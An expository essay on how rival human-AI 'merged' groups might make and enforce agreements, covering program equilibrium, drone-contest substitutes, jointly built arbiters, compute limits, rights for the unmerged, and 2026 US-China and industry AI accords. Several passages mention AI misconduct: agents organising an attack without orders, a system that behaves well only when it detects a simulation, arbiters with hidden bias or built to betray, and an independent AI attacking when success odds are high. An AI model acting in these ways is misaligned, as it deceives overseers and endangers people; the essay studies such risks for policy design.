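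A treaty could avoid much of this problem by inspecting only the people who can start a war. If North has 10 million members and 500 of them can order an attack, those 500 could accept close inspection as a condition of office, as officials accept background checks today. Inspecting them would not be enough if other members' AI partners could organise an attack without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

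No inspection can show what the human part of a merged person will want next year, but that matters less if weapons fire only when that part and its AI partner both approve. If each would wrongly approve an attack 10% of the time, and they judged independently, both would do so 1% of the time. In practice they influence each other, so the joint error rate would probably be between 1% and 10%.

She might also replace a partner that refused. To prevent this, the weapons would have to reject any partner that South hadn't tested. North would then need South's cooperation to repair its defences, and would be unlikely to accept this unless South accepted the same restriction.

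### Programs that read each other's code

Two AI systems might keep a deal without a court to enforce it if each could read the other's program before acting. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads both players' programs and then chooses a move.

In the prisoner's dilemma over human review, two groups, North and South, each get 10 if both keep review and 7 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that group gets 14 and the other gets 4. Suppose North submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep review. Otherwise, drop it." If South submits the same program, both keep review and get 10. If South submits a different one, North drops review and South gets at most 7.

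| South's program | What North's program does | South gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Keeps review | 10 |
| Always drop review | Drops review | 7 |
| Always keep review | Drops review | 4 |

South does best by submitting the same program, and North then has no reason to change its own. Both keep review even if they play only once and nobody can punish cheating afterwards.

This program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so if South's engineers add one harmless line, both groups drop review. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) later studied a more forgiving program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

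Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each occasionally cooperates without running a simulation. If this happens 1% of the time, a chain of simulations has an average length of 100. A group that always drops review against this program gets 14 in 1% of cases and 7 in the rest. Its average is 7.07, which is less than the 10 it would get by keeping review.

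These programs can enforce unfair deals as well as fair ones. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own, which is 7 in this game. North could submit a program that drops review half the time and punishes South unless South always keeps review. North would then average 12 and South 7, and South would gain nothing by refusing. If South submitted an equally demanding program, both would drop review, as in the commitment race.

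Real AI systems are also much harder to read than a program of a few lines. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them what it will do in a crisis. The other side could simulate the system without understanding the numbers, but the system might recognise the simulation and behave well only there. Each side also still has to know that the other will run the program it showed, which again requires the sealed computer.

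The human part of a merged person has no code to read. Program equilibrium therefore suits decisions that people have handed over completely to a program, such as releasing a payment or shutting down a data centre. It can't make North's voters keep a promise unless they have given up the power to override the program.

### A less harmful contest

Sometimes two groups can't agree on a fair division and don't want to reveal how far they would go. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a change that would leave both groups better off without settling the dispute for them. The groups let their delegates bargain as before, but agree in advance to replace the worst outcomes with milder ones.

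Suppose North and South each send an AI delegate to bargain over a region. Each delegate can demand most of it or yield. If both demand most of it, North and South go to war. They could instead agree to settle such a clash by having drones fight over an empty island, which would do far less harm than a war.

| What the delegates do | Result with a real war (North, South) | Result with a drone contest (North, South) |
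|---|---|---|
| North demands, South yields | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| North yields, South demands | 2, 8 | 2, 8 |
| Both yield | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both demand | −20, −20 | −2, −2 |

The delegates must treat the drone contest as though it gave each side a payoff of −20. They will then make the same demands as before, and neither group can end up worse off, whatever the delegates do. If the delegates clash 20% of the time and each group otherwise averages 5, the change raises each group's average from 0 to 3.6. This improvement is "safe" because the groups don't need to know how likely a clash is.

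If the delegates start to treat the contest as harmless, they have less reason to yield. If both then always demand the region, each group gets −2 every time, which is worse than the original 0. An engineer might be able to train an AI delegate to treat the drones as seriously as real soldiers and let the other side test the delegate. A merged delegate is less reliable, because her human part knows that the island is empty. The loser must also accept the result, so the agreement works best if each group has already placed the disputed asset beyond its own reach.

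One group can sometimes do something similar alone by training its AI partner to care about a substitute, such as a worthless digital token, as much as it cares about the group's people. An extortioner might then threaten the token instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The partner would have to give in as often as it did when people were threatened. If it gave in less often, the extortioner would prefer to threaten people, and if it gave in more often, the extortioner would make more threats.

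### A jointly built arbiter

North and South could also build an AI system to judge their disputes. This arbiter would leave both groups with their own AI systems and most of their property, unlike the joint successor that Dai described. Engineers from both sides would choose its training data, watch the training, test the result and then lock it so that any change would need both groups' approval.

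The arbiter wouldn't need an army if it held a deposit from each group. Suppose North can gain 5 units by breaking an agreement, and the arbiter catches half of all breaches. A deposit of more than 10 units then makes cheating unprofitable. If North's economy doubles, its gain from cheating might double too, and the deposit would then have to double. A fast-growing group might refuse to add to its deposit.

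Each side would worry that the arbiter secretly favoured the other. In commercial arbitration, each party often chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If North, South and the unmerged group each supplied one AI arbiter, and each arbiter independently had a 10% chance of a hidden bias, the chance that two or more were biased would be 2.8%. If all three shared a base model, that chance could be close to 10%.

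Letting the unmerged choose an arbiter would also make it harder for North and South to settle their differences at the unmerged group's expense. The independent AI system would ask for a say too, at least before handing over a deposit. People would have to rely partly on AI partners to check the arbiter, and those partners might not be trustworthy. In *AI 2027*, two governments trust a jointly designed system that their own AI systems have built to betray them.

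### Limits on pace

Unlike an arbiter, a slower shift in power can remove the declining side's temptation to attack before its rival becomes too strong, because it gives that side time to accept a series of smaller concessions.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes stopping before anyone builds superintelligence. He wants to prevent AI systems from combining high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds the best humans. He would instead build "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would lack at least one of these properties, or keep it weak enough for people to stay in control.

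Governments would first require companies to measure and report the computing power they use. They would then set hard limits on how much computation anyone could use to train or run a system. Limits on running a system matter because a system with more computing power can also think faster. Aguirre also proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties, so they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from this liability.

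These rules would also limit merging. A person whose AI partner makes most of her decisions depends on a highly autonomous general system, so if governments allowed only tools, most people would probably stay near the unmerged end of the spectrum. Aguirre would permit more independent systems later, once people understood them well enough and humanity as a whole had decided to build them.

Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits through them. Security features in the chips could help. The United States already uses the supply chain for a different purpose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.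 China is trying to build its own supply, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. If it catches up, its chip makers would have to join any agreement too.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If the computation needed for the same result halves every year, developers will be able to do eight times as much within the limit after three years. Inspections would also have to be frequent enough to leave time to respond to a violation. If a group that broke the agreement could build superintelligence in three months, monthly inspections would leave at least two months to respond. With inspections every six months, the group might finish before anyone noticed.

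An actor that is behind may see a limit as a way to keep it behind. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), from the Los Angeles Times, quotes former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan as saying that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits as "a trap". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media thought the same warnings were meant to help the United States. In the four-actor example, South might refuse a freeze that indefinitely left it with 30 units of power to North's 40.

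Sharing new capabilities could make limits more acceptable. Suppose every group's abilities grow by 50% a year and South is two years behind North, so North is 2.25 times as capable. If North had to share each advance within six months, it would be only about 1.2 times as capable. But North would have less reason to invent, and it could reasonably refuse to share anything that helped a small group make weapons. Unmerged people might also be unable to use a capability that requires a close connection with an AI partner, so they would need to receive its benefits instead, such as a new medicine or a defence against hacking.

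Groups could also limit enhancement directly, for example by allowing only four updates to AI partners a year and requiring a month's notice of what each would change. They would need exceptions for urgent repairs, and a dishonest group could exploit these. The independent AI system might not sign such an agreement, but limits built into chips could still restrain it as long as it relied on hardware that others made.

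### Rights for the weaker side

The unmerged may fear subjection even if no one plans to attack them. A right to stay unmerged would have to protect access to basic services as well as the choice to refuse an implant. If hospitals, banks and courts deal only with AI partners, a person who refuses one can't take part in ordinary life. North and South could require these services to stay open to unmerged people, and could guarantee them an income so that they didn't have to merge to earn a living.

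The hard part is making the stronger groups honour these rights later. Hanson proposes putting everyone under the same laws, so that the stronger groups need those laws too. The unmerged could also keep physical control of something the others depend on, such as power stations that work without AI, but this would make the power stations a target. A deposit held by an arbiter would be less provocative.

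Children need separate rules because they can't give full consent. UNESCO's recommendation advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for anything but treatment, since their brains are still developing. The same principle could apply to deep delegation to AI. If every child grew up with some independent judgement, more adults could choose whether to merge, and could leave if they regretted it. Merged parents might object that their children were falling behind.

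A right to leave a merged group would protect its members from their own leaders. It would also make the group less dangerous to others, since members who opposed a war could leave. A departing member would need a copy of her memories and records, help in living without an AI partner, and another group willing to take her, as Chen's persecuted agents would.

A member who has delegated to an AI partner for twenty years may be legally free to leave the group but unable to cope alone. Groups could test this by having every member spend a few weeks a year with the partner switched off. An official could also interview members during those weeks, when the partner couldn't answer for them, to find out whether they wanted to leave. However, a person who had just lost most of her abilities might not be in a fit state to decide.

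Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the threat of shutdown could trap people and an AI system with its own goals in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to attack first. To prevent such a war, they propose giving AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Both sides could then profit from many small trades, and would lose that profit by fighting.

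Suppose trade is worth 3 a year to the independent AI system, which values each year at 95% of the one before. Peace is then worth 60 in total. A successful attack would be worth 80 and a failed one nothing. If an attack has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 40 on average, so the system keeps trading. If the chance is 80%, an attack is worth 64, so the system attacks. Property rights could raise the chance of success enough to make an attack worthwhile, because they could help the system grow richer. Trade also requires people to keep having something to sell, which becomes less likely if copies of AI systems can do nearly all work more cheaply.

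It is unclear how these rights would apply to an AI partner. If the partner could own property separately, a member who left her group might go through something like a divorce, in which a court would divide money and memories between her and the partner. If the law treated the two as one person, the partner would have no protection against her, and she might have none against it.

Each group could also agree to police its own members, an arrangement Fearon and Laitin found can prevent feuds. For merged groups, the agreement would have to set a deadline for reporting an offence, require the group to release the relevant AI records, and specify the compensation in advance. Without outside access to those records, a group could blame one member for something its AI system had done.

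### What governments and companies have agreed so far

Governments and companies have recently made several agreements about AI, although none is about merged groups. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports that talks earlier that year had gone badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to try talks again.

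In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* are nearly identical, but the American one covers "SI incidents", meaning superintelligence, and the Chinese one "AI incidents". The White House uses both terms for the same technology, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that an executive order of 29 September gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI. If that definition is narrow, the two governments may disagree about when to use the channel.

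The White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and didn't specify which incidents count or what information each side must share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and technical staff to send the alerts. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

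A similar channel could help merged groups avoid an accidental war. If a faulty update made North's AI partners start probing South's networks, North could explain the fault before South mistook the probing for an attack. But South would also learn that North's members were temporarily unreliable, and might take the opportunity to strike. North would be more willing to use the channel if it could repair the fault first, or if South couldn't exploit it quickly. Triolo makes the related point that how long the present channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

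Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had predicted that the new dialogue would include exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

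The rule about military operations would be hard to apply to merged groups, because it depends on telling a human decision from a machine's. A merged general who approves whatever her AI partner recommends would formally comply with it. Groups could require an unmerged officer to approve an attack as well, or have the general decide with her partner switched off. Without the partner, she might make a worse decision, and rivals would have to trust that it really was off.

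Companies have made a separate agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to do four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

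- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems get fixed

This is close to a group policing its own members. The monitoring would transfer easily, since a developer could watch AI partners for signs of hacking in the same way. The auditing would need changes before it could reassure a rival. Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a particular testing method, and the auditors report to the company's own board committee. South would want to choose one of North's auditors and read the findings. The people merged with a company's system would also want to read them.

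The accord leaves open whether governments should later turn its promises into law. Until they do, a company can abandon those promises without breaking the law. No Chinese company signed, so the accord gives American companies no assurance that their Chinese competitors are taking the same precautions.

### Whether anyone could enforce an agreement

A sceptic could argue that agreements like these will hold only while nobody has much reason to break them. No police force could compel North or South to comply, software is easy to copy and hide, and a group that reached superintelligence first might no longer care about the penalties. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

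Past arms control gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922 worked better. It limited battleships, which are hard to hide, and lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936. Large data centres are also hard to hide, whereas a stolen copy of an AI system, like a flask of germs, is easy to hide. An agreement about computing power should therefore be easier to check than one about what people do with software they already have.

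Rivals can also punish a breach without any authority above them, and they don't have to catch every breach to deter cheating. Suppose North would gain 20 from an undetected breach and lose 50 if the others found out and cut off trade. North does better to comply if its chance of getting caught is above 29%. If an undetected breach would let North rule permanently, which it values at 1,000, the chance would have to be above 95%. Limits on pace make the first case more likely, because a single breach then can't give a group permanent rule before the next inspection.

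Punishment still requires the other groups to act together, and North could offer South a share of its gains not to take part. An automatic penalty would avoid this problem. For example, AI chips could stop working unless inspectors renewed their permission every month. But whoever controlled the permissions could disable any group's AI partners, so the groups would have to share that control. If renewal needed every group's approval, one hostile group could shut down all the others' chips. If it needed only a majority, North and South could shut down the unmerged group's chips.
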